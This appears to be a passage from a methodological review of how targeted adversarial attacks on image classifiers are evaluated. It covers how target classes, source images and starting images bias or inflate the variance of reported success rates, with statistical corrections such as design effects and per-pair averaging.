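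The target's score must also exceed that of every other class, so the true distance is at least the largest value of (z_k(x) − z_t(x)) / ‖w_k − w_t‖ over all rival classes k. Crowding can therefore make a target hard to reach even when the source class is easy to leave.

Distance to the boundary explains more of the results than similarity does, but the argument can become circular. Kotyan and Vargas inferred that the boundaries were close from the attacks' success, so that closeness is not independent evidence of why the attacks succeeded. The ImageNet study offers better support because the model's scores on an image before any attack largely predicted which class it would assign to the attacked image. The differences between those scores are the numerator of the fraction.

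The distance to a target class also depends on which changes the attack may make. A one-pixel attack can move an image only along a few directions, so it cannot exploit a boundary that lies close in another direction. On AllConv, allowing three pixels instead of one raised the targeted success rate from 19.8% to 40.6%. A class that is hard to reach with a sparse attack may be easy to reach by changing every pixel slightly.

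### The size of a class's region

Some targets may be hard because the model assigns few possible images to them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) expresses this idea mathematically by treating images as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, with one dimension per pixel value. If a region fills at least half the cube's volume, the share of points farther than r from it is at most e^(−πr²).

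A target region usually fills much less than half the cube. But the same inequality limits how far it has to expand before it does. If the region fills a share V of the volume, it reaches half after expanding by at most

r = √(ln(1/V) / π).

This distance is 0.86 for V = 1/10, 1.48 for V = 1/1,000, and 2.10 for V = 1/1,000,000, so making a region a thousand times smaller adds little to the limit. Since the limit does not grow with the number of pixels, the extra change per pixel becomes negligible as images get larger. This is the basis for the paper's theorem that choosing a target requires almost no extra change in very high dimensions.

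A change that is almost nothing per pixel can still be large for an adversarial attack. Carlini and Wagner reached their easiest ImageNet targets at an average l2 distance of 0.32, so one target could be several times harder than another and still fall within an allowance of 1.48. The theorem also assumes that images of each class are spread fairly evenly through the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured three image datasets and found that each class instead occupied a tiny part of the space, and that a bound of this type gave no useful prediction. Their experiments still showed only a modest gap between targeted and untargeted attacks, and the gap shrank as resolution rose. These results are averages, so they do not show whether the hard targets have small regions.

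Su and colleagues propose that shape also matters. If a class's region is long and thin, its own images lie close to the edge and are easy to push out, while other images are hard to push in. This matches the results for "ship" on Network in Network. It cannot be the usual case in their data, though, because most classes that were vulnerable as sources were also vulnerable as targets. Nobody measured the regions in these experiments, so size and shape are plausible but untested causes.

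### Colours and textures that are hard to imitate

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* instead suggests that its hard targets are classes that networks recognise by colour or other broad features of the image, which a small perturbation cannot easily reproduce. This sounds reasonable for "road", since photographs of roads tend to have large, smooth grey areas, and an attacker who can change each pixel value by only an eighth of its range cannot turn a red apple grey.

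The paper's data contradict the simplest form of the explanation. The "road" pattern worked on 93.1% of images with ViT and 87.1% with Swin, so a pattern within the limit can contain enough evidence of a road for some networks. The explanation can be right only if the convolutional networks rely on a feature that the pattern lacks and the transformers don't need. Testing that would require changing the colours or broad shading of real road images and seeing which networks stop recognising them.

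The CLIP attack may struggle with some classes because it can't reproduce their look. If so, a distinctive look should help an attack that can reproduce it. The style attack, which can replace colour and texture outright, does best on classes with a distinctive look, which gives the explanation some indirect support. The two experiments used different targets and networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

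### Target, pair, model or attack?

A simple model helps to separate the possible sources of difficulty. For one attack and one victim model, with p(s,t) as before, write

ln[p(s,t) / (1 − p(s,t))] = m + a(s) + b(t) + c(s,t).

Here m sets the general level, a(s) measures how easy the source class is to leave, b(t) measures how easy the target class is to reach, and c(s,t) is the effect specific to the pair. If all the c values were zero, the targets would have the same order of difficulty from every source.

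To show that pairs matter in this sense, we need to compare at least two sources and two targets. Nines might become sevens more easily than sevens become nines because 9 is generally an easy source and a hard target, and *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* lists 9 among the three most vulnerable source digits. Similarly, cats become dogs more often than they become automobiles, but "dog" could be the easier target from every source. We could test this by checking whether "dog" is also easier than "automobile" when the source is a truck.

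*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021) compared source classes across targets and found that the ones that worked best changed with the target. This is better evidence for a pair effect than one easy pair. The CLIP tables combine all sources, so they cannot separate the target effect b(t) from an average of the pair effects c(s,t).

The differences between target classes also depend on the victim model and the attack. "Bicycle" leads "road" by 81 points against ResNets but by only 4 against ViT. On EfficientNetV2-B0, the most similar target had a 26-point advantage under the fast gradient sign method and none under projected gradient descent. In decision-based attacks, the starting image affects difficulty too, and Vo and colleagues define their hard cases by the source image and starting image together.

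Difficulty therefore depends on the combination of source, target, model and attack. Some targets may be hard across many networks. "Labrador retriever" is the best candidate here, but the evidence for it comes from a single attack. A list of hard classes measured with one attack and one model is a poor guide to which targets will be hard in another evaluation.

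## How repeated targets distort an average

Some target classes are much easier to reach than others, so a test that reuses the same few targets can give a success rate far from the attack's average over all class pairs. The rule for choosing targets may be biased, consistently favouring easy or hard ones, or a fair rule may pick unusually easy or hard ones by chance. In either case, attacking more images with the same targets does not correct the error.

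### Bias from uneven weights

A test set's expected success rate, as defined earlier, is the weighted sum Σ w(s,t) · p(s,t). Suppose the evaluator wants the plain average over all pairs. Each pair then has the weight u = 1/(K(K − 1)), and the error of the reported rate is

error = Σ [w(s,t) − u] · p(s,t).

If airplane is the only target in the three-class example, two pairs each have a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/6, and the other four have a weight of zero. The error is (30 + 20)/3 − (90 + 80 + 50 + 40)/6 = −26.7 points, so the team reported 25% when the true average was 51.7%.

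Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the differences w − u add up to zero. Subtracting the average success rate from every p therefore leaves the sum unchanged, and the error becomes

error = K(K − 1) · cov(w, p),

where the covariance runs over all class pairs. It is zero if the weights are uniform or if every pair is equally difficult. It is also zero if the weights are uneven but uncorrelated with the success rates. The next-label rule comes close to this in the three-class example. It tests only cat → dog, dog → airplane and airplane → cat, and its average of 53.3% is less than two points too high. But that was luck, and an evaluator who had tested only those three pairs could not have known it.

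Many test sets include some pairs equally often and leave out the rest. For these, the formula reduces to an identity that Meng published in 2018 for survey samples, and which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) sets out:

error = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ.

Here f is the share of pairs in the test, σ is the standard deviation of the success rates over all pairs, and ρ is the correlation between whether a pair is in the test and its success rate. For the airplane-only test, f is 1/3, σ is 25.4 points and ρ is −0.74, which again gives −26.7 points.

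The square root is larger when a test covers a smaller share of the pairs, so small tests are more sensitive to the choice of pairs. The next-label rule covers a ninth of the CIFAR-10 pairs, which gives a root of 2.8. If σ were 20 points, a correlation of 0.1 would produce an error of 5.7 points. For 1,000 of the 999,000 ImageNet pairs, the root is 31.6, and a correlation of 0.01 would produce an error of 6.3 points. Choosing those 1,000 pairs at random typically keeps the correlation to about 0.001, for an error of about 0.6 points.

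None of the three factors depends on the number of images per pair, so adding images only makes the wrong average more precise. Meng summed up the same danger in surveys as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *Big data, big problems* (2021) points out that anyone who knows the true average can calculate ρ. Results for all 90 CIFAR-10 pairs would give that average, and so show how biased the next-label rule is for a given attack and model.

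An evaluator can remove the bias afterwards by calculating a success rate for each pair of source and target classes and averaging those rates with equal weight. This works only if the test includes every pair at least once, since a missing pair has no rate to average. It also increases chance error, because a pair with two images counts as much as one with fifty.

### A fair draw can still give a bad list

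Drawing targets at random gives every class the same chance of selection, so the method is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many repetitions. But an evaluator usually draws only one list, so the error from that list is not averaged out.

Suppose the team in the three-class example picks its single target class at random. It will report 65% if it draws cat or dog and 25% if it draws airplane. The average over the three possible draws is 51.7%, which is correct, but each individual result is at least 13 points off.

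The same can happen with a longer list. If an attack on a dataset with 100 classes succeeds 82.5% of the time for 80 of the targets and 14.6% of the time for the other 20, its true average is 68.9%. An evaluator who draws five targets at random has a 32% chance of getting no hard ones and reporting 82.5%, a 42% chance of getting one and reporting the correct average, and a 21% chance of getting two and reporting 55.3%. Using more images per target would not change these odds.

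"Random targets" can mean one short list for the whole test set or a separate draw for each image. Both give an unbiased average, but separate draws give a much more precise one. With separate draws, each attack samples both a new image and a new target, so a hard class affects only the few images that draw it, whereas a hard class in a shared list of five affects a fifth of the test.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* uses class 8 as the default target in each of its four datasets. This class is "bicycle" in CIFAR-100 and "hen" in ImageNet. The repeated number suggests that neither class was chosen for being easy, but each had the highest average success rate of the five targets tested in its dataset. Averaged over the network families, "bicycle" reached 93.6%, compared with 77.7% for all five CIFAR-100 targets, and "hen" reached 69.7%, compared with 58.6% for all five ImageNet targets. Reporting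 only the default target would therefore overstate the five-target average by about 16 points on CIFAR-100 and 11 on ImageNet.

### How much sources, targets and pairs contribute

To calculate how far off a typical draw will be, we can split each success rate into parts, as in the model of difficulty above but on the plain percentage scale:

p(s,t) = μ + a(s) + b(t) + c(s,t).

Here μ is the overall average, a(s) is the effect of the source class, b(t) is the effect of the target class, and c(s,t) is the interaction, meaning whatever is peculiar to the pair. Suppose an evaluator draws S source classes and T target classes at random and tests every combination. The average over this grid is μ plus the average of the S source effects, the average of the T target effects and the average of the S × T interactions. If the effects are independent, their variances add up:

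variance ≈ var(a)/S + var(b)/T + var(c)/(S × T) + sampling noise.

The sampling noise comes from testing a limited number of images per pair, and it is the only part that shrinks when the evaluator adds images. The formula ignores the few cells where the source and target are the same class. It also treats the classes as draws from a very long list, so it overstates the error when T is a large share of the classes in the dataset. If a test includes all ten CIFAR-10 targets equally, the target term disappears for conclusions about CIFAR-10 but remains for conclusions about image classes in general.

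The following figures illustrate the formula with a hypothetical attack whose standard deviations are 10 points for source effects, 20 for target effects and 15 for interactions. Every design tests 100 class pairs, and the standard errors exclude sampling noise.

| Design | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 sources, 1 target | 20.1 |
| 50 sources × 2 targets | 14.3 |
| 10 sources × 10 targets | 7.2 |
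| 5 sources × 20 targets | 6.5 |
| 100 pairs, each with its own source and target | 2.7 |

With ten images per pair, sampling noise has a standard error of at most 1.6 points. In the 50 × 2 design, this raises the total standard error from 14.3 to only 14.4, so more images would barely improve precision. The last design is the most precise because it never repeats a source or a target. A full grid is useful instead for separating target effects from interactions.

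Real test sets often have gaps and use some targets more than others. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, derives the variance for such tables. If N is the number of attack instances and n(t) is the number with target t, the target effects contribute

ν · var(b)/N, where ν = Σ n(t)²/N.

The quantity ν is the average number of instances that share a target with a given instance, counting the instance itself. A test with 1,000 instances split equally over five targets has ν = 200, so the contribution is var(b)/5, the same as in a full grid. If one target has 800 instances and the other four have 50 each, ν rises to 650 and the contribution becomes 0.65 · var(b), as if the test had about one and a half targets.

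Owen developed the formula for data such as Netflix's more than 100 million film ratings, where ν is about 56,200 for films. Treating those ratings as independent would understate the films' contribution to the variance by roughly that factor. The common method of resampling individual results with replacement has the same flaw, because it ignores which results share a film or, in an attack test, a target.

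### Five targets on CIFAR-100

The ResNet results from *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* show how much a single target class can affect an average. The success rates for the five CIFAR-100 targets were 95.3%, 65.3%, 82.4%, 14.6% and 87.0%, with a mean of 68.9%. Without "road", the hardest of the five, the mean would be 82.5%.

The standard deviation of the five rates is 32.3 points, so the standard error of their mean is

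32.3 / √5 ≈ 14.4 points.

The usual binomial formula gives a very different answer. If an evaluator treated the mean as the result of 10,000 independent trials, the standard error would be

√(0.689 × 0.311 / 10,000) ≈ 0.5 points.

The binomial figure describes how much the mean would change if the evaluator kept the same five targets and drew new images. The larger figure, which is about 30 times the size, describes how much the mean would change with five new targets. The larger figure is the relevant one for a claim about the attack on CIFAR-100 in general.

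Even the 14-point figure is approximate, because the formula assumes randomly drawn targets and the researchers used evenly spaced class numbers (8, 28, 48, 68 and 88). CIFAR-100 numbers its classes alphabetically, and alphabetical order probably has little to do with difficulty, so even spacing should behave much like random selection. This argument is weaker for ImageNet, which puts most animals together at the start of its list. Evenly spaced numbers there spread the targets over different kinds of object, so the formula may overstate the error.

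A standard deviation from only five values is also unreliable. If the researchers had happened to test only the four easier targets, they would have found a mean of 82.5% with a standard error of 6.3 points. This would have overstated the attack's success and made the estimate look more precise, because the omitted class was the main evidence that targets differ.

The error also depends on the victim model. For the ViT family of vision transformers, the same five targets had success rates between 90.2% and 97.9%, with a mean of 94.8% and a standard error of only 1.4 points. Five targets may be plenty for one family of networks but far too few for another, and the evaluator cannot know which without testing several.

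Brain-imaging research has had a similar problem. In many experiments, dozens of participants look at the same small set of pictures or words, and the researchers generalise to all pictures or words of that kind. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found that 63 of 100 randomly selected experiments did this. The pictures or words correspond to the target classes, and the participants to the source images.

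Simulations by Westfall and colleagues compared the standard analysis with one that allowed for differences between pictures. When these differences were moderate, allowing for them reduced the measured strength of the effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 pictures, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 pictures. Adding participants made the standard analysis more misleading, just as adding images does when the target list stays the same. Westfall and colleagues also note that the standard analysis is correct if every participant sees entirely different pictures. Similarly, the binomial formula is appropriate for an attack test if each image has its own random target and the images are also a random sample.

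### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a compact way to express the cost of repetition. Suppose a test uses T targets with m attack instances each, for a total of N = mT. Let σ² be the variance of a single outcome, and let ρ now stand for the correlation between two outcomes with the same target. The sum of the m outcomes for one target contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of size ρσ², so its variance is mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Adding up the T targets and dividing by N² gives

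variance of the average = (σ²/N) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It is 1 if the outcomes are unrelated and m if every instance with the same target has the same result. Dividing N by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise average.

The correlation ρ is the share of total variance that lies between targets. For the five ResNet rates, the variance between targets is 0.104 and the average variance within a target is 0.131, so ρ = 0.104/0.235 ≈ 0.44. With 2,000 instances per target, the design effect is 1 + 1,999 × 0.44, or about 890. The 10,000 attack instances therefore estimate the average about as precisely as 11 independent ones would.

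Even a low correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size. For the ViT family, ρ is only about 0.02, but with 2,000 instances per target the design effect is about 42, so the 10,000 instances are equivalent to about 240 independent ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the same effect in tests of language models. One test consists of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. The standard error was 0.86 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.62 points when he allowed for the shared problems, a design effect of about 3.5. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. The effect can be much larger in attack tests because thousands of instances may share one target.

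Miller's method sums the products of the deviations within each group, so the evaluator does not have to assume that ρ is the same for every target. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that a model with one random effect per group gives the same correction when the groups are alike, but is only an approximation otherwise. For the five ResNet rates, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 12.9 points, slightly below 14.4 because the formula does not correct for estimating the mean from so few groups.

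The design effect also shows how to allocate a fixed number of attack instances. The next table divides 10,000 instances among different numbers of targets, using the ResNet value of ρ.

| Targets | Instances per target | Design effect | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 4,434 | 32.3 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 887 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 444 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 500 | 222 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 200 | 89 | 4.6 |

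Increasing the number of targets from five to 50 cuts the error by more than two thirds without running more attacks. Running ten times as many attacks with only five targets would leave the error at 14.4 points. On CIFAR-100, the error with 50 targets is even lower, about 3.2 points, because they make up half of all classes. With all 100 classes as targets, only the sampling noise of about 0.4 points remains.

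Adding targets takes more computation for some attacks than for others. An attack that computes a new change for each image can switch targets without extra computation, but the attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* needs a new pattern for each target, which takes another run of 5,000 optimisation steps. Testing an existing pattern on more images takes little computation, which may be why studies of such attacks tend to have many images and few targets.

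### Comparing two attacks

A comparison between two attacks is often more reliable than either attack's average, because both can be run on the same attack instances, so the shared difficulty of the targets cancels out. Suppose attack A succeeds on 90% of images for easy targets and 20% for hard ones, while attack B succeeds on 85% and 15%. Depending on the target list, A could score anything from 20% to 90% and B anything from 15% to 85%, but A leads by five percentage points on any list used for both.

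In general, if b_A and b_B are the target effects for the two attacks, the target part of the variance of the difference is

[var(b_A) + var(b_B) − 2 cov(b_A, b_B)] / T.

The more closely target difficulty matches across the two attacks, the larger the covariance and the smaller the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point about language models, and notes that the variance can fall to zero if the two sets of results are perfectly correlated. The remaining error comes from the interaction between attack and target, which occurs when a target is relatively easier for one attack than for the other.

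The CIFAR-100 results show both possibilities, although they compare victim models rather than attacks. The mean success rate over the five targets was 4.4 points higher for MobileNet than for ResNet. If the two means were treated as coming from separate target lists, the standard error of their difference would be 20.6 points. Comparing the networks target by target reduces it to 2.7 points, because "road" was a very hard target and "bicycle" an easy one on both networks.

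The ViT mean was 25.8 points higher than the ResNet mean. Comparing the two families target by target reduces the standard error here only from 14.5 to 14.2 points. The gap was 2.1 points for "bicycle" and 78.5 for "road", so testing only the default target, "bicycle", would have made the families look about equally vulnerable.

An interaction can also reverse a ranking. In the following invented case, a dataset has ten possible targets, and we ignore differences between source classes.

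| | Seven ordinary targets | Three hard targets | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Attack B | 72% | 72% | 72% |

Attack B is better on average by three points. Suppose an evaluator draws three targets at random and gives both attacks exactly the same images and targets. The possible results are:

| Hard targets drawn | Probability | Attack A | Attack B | Apparent winner |
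|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.2% | 90.0% | 72% | A, by 18 points |
| 1 | 52.5% | 66.7% | 72% | B, by 5.3 points |
| 2 | 17.5% | 43.3% | 72% | B, by 28.7 points |
| 3 | 0.8% | 20.0% | 72% | B, by 52 points |

The evaluator picks the wrong winner 29% of the time, always with A ahead by 18 points. With 1,000 images per target, the standard error from sampling images would be about one point, so this lead would look conclusive. Comparing results by target would not reveal the mistake either, since A leads by 18 points on all three. If the draw includes one hard target, the differences are 18, 18 and −52 points. Their mean has a standard error of 23 points, which correctly indicates that three targets are too few to pick a winner.

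*Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* reports a similar pattern on ImageNet. It computed changes to 5,000 images on one network and tested them on another. For each image, it ranked the classes by the model's confidence, so rank 2 is normally the most plausible wrong class and rank 1,000 the least. The table compares the momentum iterative method with the best version of the paper's Pair-wise Alignment Attack.

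| Target's rank | Momentum iterative method | Pair-wise Alignment Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.78% | 37.98% |
| 10 | 23.62% | 21.10% |
| 100 | 5.24% | 11.20% |
| 500 | 0.88% | 5.12% |
| 1,000 | 0.22% | 1.74% |

The older method does better than the new attack at the two easiest ranks and worse at the other three. If the five ranks count equally, the older method averages 16.5% and the new attack 15.4%. With random targets on the same pair of networks, the new attack does better, at 6.08% to 2.44%, because most of the 999 wrong classes are far down the ranking. The paper argues that rank 2 matters less in practice because it is the easiest setting. That is a judgement about the attacker's goals, and which attack does better overall depends on it.

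The paper argues for ranked targets partly on the grounds that random ones make results fluctuate. Its reported rates suggest that low success is a large part of the problem. If each of the 5,000 images has its own random target, the standard errors for 6.08% and 2.44% are only about 0.3 and 0.2 points, so the gap is well beyond chance. On another pair of networks, the two attacks succeeded on only 14 and 15 images (0.28% and 0.30%), so those results can't show which attack is better. Easier targets would produce more successes but would also change which image-target pairs the average describes.

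An evaluator cannot estimate the interaction with only one target. The main ImageNet comparison in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* appears to use only "hen", since its figures for the new attack exactly match the "hen" results. The new attack averages 69.7% across seven network families, and the next best attack, CGNC, averages 66.9%. The new attack's average falls to 23.0% when the target is "Labrador retriever". If CGNC's average drops slightly less on such classes, CGNC could be the stronger attack on most of ImageNet.

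## Effects of the source image and the starting image

A test with a good spread of target classes can still give misleading results if its source images are unusually easy or hard to attack. Decision-based attacks also depend on the choice of starting image. An attack may end very close to the source image with one starting image but get stuck far from it with another of the same class.

### Fragile and hard source images

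Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the effectiveness of transfer attacks on ImageNet varies with the source image. They used seven networks: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L). Their source images were the 19,025 validation images that all seven classified correctly.

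Each image was attacked on each of seven networks with projected gradient descent, the momentum iterative method, and Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the results were tested to see whether they fooled the other six networks. This gives 42 pairs of surrogate and victim model per image. Across all pairs, the success rates calculated from the published counts are 22% for projected gradient descent, 14% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 67% for the momentum method.

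Each attack targeted a random wrong class and switched to another if that target failed, up to five times. But a transfer counted as successful if the victim model gave any wrong label, so these are untargeted success rates.

To find images whose predicted label changes easily, Ozbulak and colleagues added random noise or changed the brightness. They limited the change to 38/255 per pixel value, as in their main settings for two of the three attacks, projected gradient descent and the momentum method. The label changed on at least one network for 9,615 images, which they call fragile. They call the other 9,410 hard, but these are unrelated to the hard cases of Vo and colleagues. Each image was tested many times, including at 77 brightness levels and with up to 11 samples of Gaussian noise on each network, which helps explain why about half were fragile. The attacks transferred far more often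 from fragile images than from hard ones.

Another way to rank images takes less computation because it uses only the model's output on the unaltered image. It divides the second-highest class probability by the highest, so a ratio near 1 means the model almost chose another class. This ratio had a correlation of 0.58 with the number of successful transfers for projected gradient descent, and of −0.64 with the l2 distance needed. The table gives that attack's success rates, in percent, for the 10% of images with the lowest ratios, for all images, and for the 10% with the highest.

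| Surrogate → victim model | Lowest ratios | All images | Highest ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L → AlexNet | 1.7 | 34.2 | 88.2 |
| AlexNet → SqueezeNet | 5.6 | 47.8 | 94.0 |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 5.4 | 33.6 | 75.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 7.4 | 29.4 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 5.4 | 27.7 | 73.2 |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 52.6 | 67.2 | 86.0 |
| ViT-B → ViT-L | 27.5 | 44.7 | 72.8 |

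The choice of images matters less for a stronger attack. The momentum method, when transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, succeeded on 80.0% of the images with the lowest ratios and 95.6% of those with the highest.

The effect on targeted success could be smaller than it appears in the table. The ratio depends only on the gap between the model's two highest scores, so it measures how close an image is to its runner-up class. A cat photograph that the model nearly labels "dog" may still be far from "airplane".

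### How much a random sample can vary

In the study's best-known result, Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from the 19,025, repeated this 10,000 times, and reported gaps of up to 12.5 percentage points between the lowest and highest success rates. Their detailed results include a slightly larger gap of 13.6 points, from 41.2% to 54.8%, for projected gradient descent examples created on AlexNet and tested on SqueezeNet.

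Most of that gap is sampling error. A success rate of 47.8% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the highest and lowest of 10,000 draws typically lie about 7.7 standard errors apart, or 12 points. Any attack with a success rate near one half would produce a similar range. Two random test sets of this size would differ by more than about 4.3 points only 5% of the time. The contrast between images with low and high ratios is much stronger evidence that source images matter.

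The paper proposes discarding images with extreme ratios and reports that this cut the largest gap from 12.5 points to 7.6. That improvement is hard to explain, because the standard error of a success rate depends almost entirely on the rate and the number of images, and the filter changed neither by much. For ViT-L to AlexNet, the filtered gap was 7.6 points, while sampling theory predicts about 10.6.

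Evaluators can make better use of the ratio by sampling from every part of its range. They could take 250 images from the quarter with the lowest ratios, 500 from the middle half and 250 from the quarter with the highest. For attacks from AlexNet to SqueezeNet, the success rates in these groups were 13.0%, 45.8% and 86.6%. Fixing the group sizes would reduce the standard error by about 15%, as much as adding 375 images to a simple random sample of 1,000. It would also keep the average unbiased, whereas discarding the extremes changes which images are being averaged.

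### What keeping only correctly classified images does

Most tests keep only source images that the victim model classifies correctly. This prevents an existing mistake from counting as a successful attack, but it also means that the success rate is measured on a different set of images for every model.

Requiring several models to be correct narrows the group further. The seven-network filter kept 38% of the ImageNet validation set. The ResNet-50 that Vo and colleagues used classifies 76% of images correctly, so a filter based on that network alone would have kept about twice as many. The remaining images are ones that even a weak network recognises, and they probably include fewer borderline cases. Classes with many lookalikes, such as dog breeds, may also lose more images, so an evaluator who wants equal numbers per source class would need to balance the set after filtering.

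Testing each model only on the images it classifies correctly can make the better model look worse. Suppose model A classifies 70 of 100 images correctly, all of them clear photographs. Model B classifies the same 70 correctly, plus another 20 that are borderline. Against either model, an attack succeeds on 30% of the clear images and 80% of the borderline ones. Its success rate is 30% against A but 41% against B, because B's test set includes the borderline images. However, B still classifies 53 of the 100 images correctly after the attack, compared with 49 for A.

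Testing both models only on the images that both classify correctly removes this problem, and here both would score 30%. But that comparison leaves out the 20 images on which they differ, so the evaluator should also report how many images each model classified correctly before the attack.

### The source class

Differences between source images do not average out if a test draws on only a few source classes. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) measured this in an unusual transfer setting in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*. They trained surrogate models on 15 broad classes and victim models on 15 others, each made up of five ImageNet classes. The surrogates had no "snake" class, so to try to make the victim models predict "snake", the attack made images resemble the surrogates' "lizard" class. It could change each pixel value by at most 16/255.

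With snake as the target, the attack succeeded on 84% of monkey images but only 32% of clothing images, averaged over six victim models. The average success rate over all source classes was 56.5%, so a test using only monkey images would have overstated it by more than 27 points. With beetle as the target, the rates ranged from 16% for fungi to 51% for terriers. The victim models had classified every source image correctly before the attack, so existing misclassifications cannot explain the differences.

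The order of the source classes by difficulty changed with the target, which Inkawhich and colleagues attribute to unforeseen interactions between features of the two classes. Similarity between the source and target classes explains the order only loosely. In both cases the easiest source was an animal and the hardest was not, but the victim models also had classes for crabs and butterflies, which resemble beetles more than terriers do. An evaluator therefore cannot expect one source class to be typical for every target.

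### From the starting image to the source image

To move from the starting image towards the source image, a decision-based attack usually begins by mixing the two. If x is the source image and x̃ the starting image, the mixtures are

x(α) = (1 − α)x + αx̃,

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the model outputs the target class, and at α = 0 the source class. The attack repeatedly halves the interval to find a point where the target label is about to disappear. Ten queries are enough to locate such a point to within a thousandth of the line, and its distance from the source image is α‖x̃ − x‖.

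The attack then moves along the decision boundary to look for a point closer to the source image. The Boundary Attack tries random steps and keeps those that preserve the target label. HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT use groups of queries to estimate a promising direction. All three can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small step makes the result worse even though a closer point exists elsewhere on the boundary. The starting image matters because it determines where on the boundary the search begins.

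Vo and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial classifier that has only two input values. They ran each attack 100,000 times from one starting point, using different random seeds. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found the closest point, and HopSkipJumpAttack found it in 2.5% of runs. A different starting point could lead all three to the closest point. These rates are weak evidence about real networks because the classifier is artificial, but the example shows why rerunning an attack does not replace changing the starting image.

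A starting image can also favour one attack over another. Vo and colleagues give an example with a car as the source image and dog as the target class, and compare two photographs of dogs as starting images. The Boundary Attack does better with one, while Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack do better with the other. Giving all attacks the same starting image is still sensible, but the choice of image can decide which attack does best on that instance.

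Reusing one starting image for every attack towards a target class makes this problem worse, because a poor one can raise the distortion for hundreds of source images. Suppose starting images cause distortion to vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, and there is no other source of error. In a CIFAR-10 test with 900 attack instances and one starting image per target class, the standard error is 0.2/√10 ≈ 0.063. With a new starting image for each instance, it is only 0.2/√900 ≈ 0.007. As with repeated targets, using more source images does not reduce the 0.063.

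### Ten starting images for each hard case

Vo and colleagues tested the effect of starting images on CIFAR-10. They took 100 hard cases (final l2 distance of at least 0.9) for the Boundary Attack and another 100 for Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack. For each source image, they tried ten random, correctly classified starting images in place of the original. Each run had a budget of 50,000 queries, so one attack could use up to 50 million queries on one subset.

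They also ran two versions of their own RamBoAttack, which switches to changing small blocks of pixels when gradient estimation stops making progress. For each case, they plotted the mean distortion over the ten starting images and its standard deviation:

| Hard cases | Attacks compared | Mean distortion | Spread between starting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for the Boundary Attack | Boundary Attack and RamBoAttack | Lower for RamBoAttack in almost all cases | Smaller for RamBoAttack in almost all cases |
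| 100 for Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack | Sign-OPT, HopSkipJumpAttack and RamBoAttack | Lower for RamBoAttack in almost all cases | Smaller for RamBoAttack in almost all cases |

The mean and the spread together help identify why a case is hard. If the distortion is high from all ten starting images, the source image or target class is probably the cause. If it is high from some and low from others, the original starting image may have been the problem. But the spread also includes the attacks' own randomness, and separating this from the effect of the starting image would require several runs from each starting image.

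The selection of cases favours RamBoAttack because each subset contains cases on which other attacks had already done badly, while RamBoAttack did not have to fail on a case for it to be included. Vo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on 100 non-hard cases and on a subset of a balanced set. All the attacks performed about equally well on the non-hard cases. On the balanced subset, RamBoAttack again generally had lower distortion and less spread. The balanced subset gives better evidence that RamBoAttack depends less on the starting image, because its cases were not chosen on the basis of other attacks' failures.

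### Starting images in patch attacks

The patch attack in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) seems at first to contradict these results. It copies a rectangle from an image of the target class onto the same position in the source image, then searches for the smallest rectangle that still makes the classifier predict the target class. The paper calls the target-class image a "target image", but the attack uses it as a starting image.

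Chen and colleagues kept 1,000 ImageNet source images fixed and drew the starting images at random five times. Against ResNet-152, the targeted attack always succeeded, and the averages barely changed:

| Draw | Average patch area (% of image) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.78 | 1,261.6 |
| 2 | 22.78 | 1,238.0 |
| 3 | 22.19 | 1,227.8 |
| 4 | 22.52 | 1,223.1 |
| 5 | 22.57 | 1,220.6 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 22.77 ± 0.60 | 1,234.2 ± 16.6 |

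The paper concludes that random starting images have very little effect on performance. That is true of the average over 1,000 source images, but the effect on a single image could be large. If the starting images are drawn independently for each source image, a standard deviation of 0.60 points in the average corresponds to

0.60 × √1,000 ≈ 19 points

for a single image. This is a rough estimate from only five draws, and it includes the attack's own randomness. Still, it is nearly as large as the average patch itself. Vo and colleagues measured the spread for individual source images, so the two studies are compatible. Starting images can matter a great deal for one attack instance and very little for the average of a large test that uses many of them.

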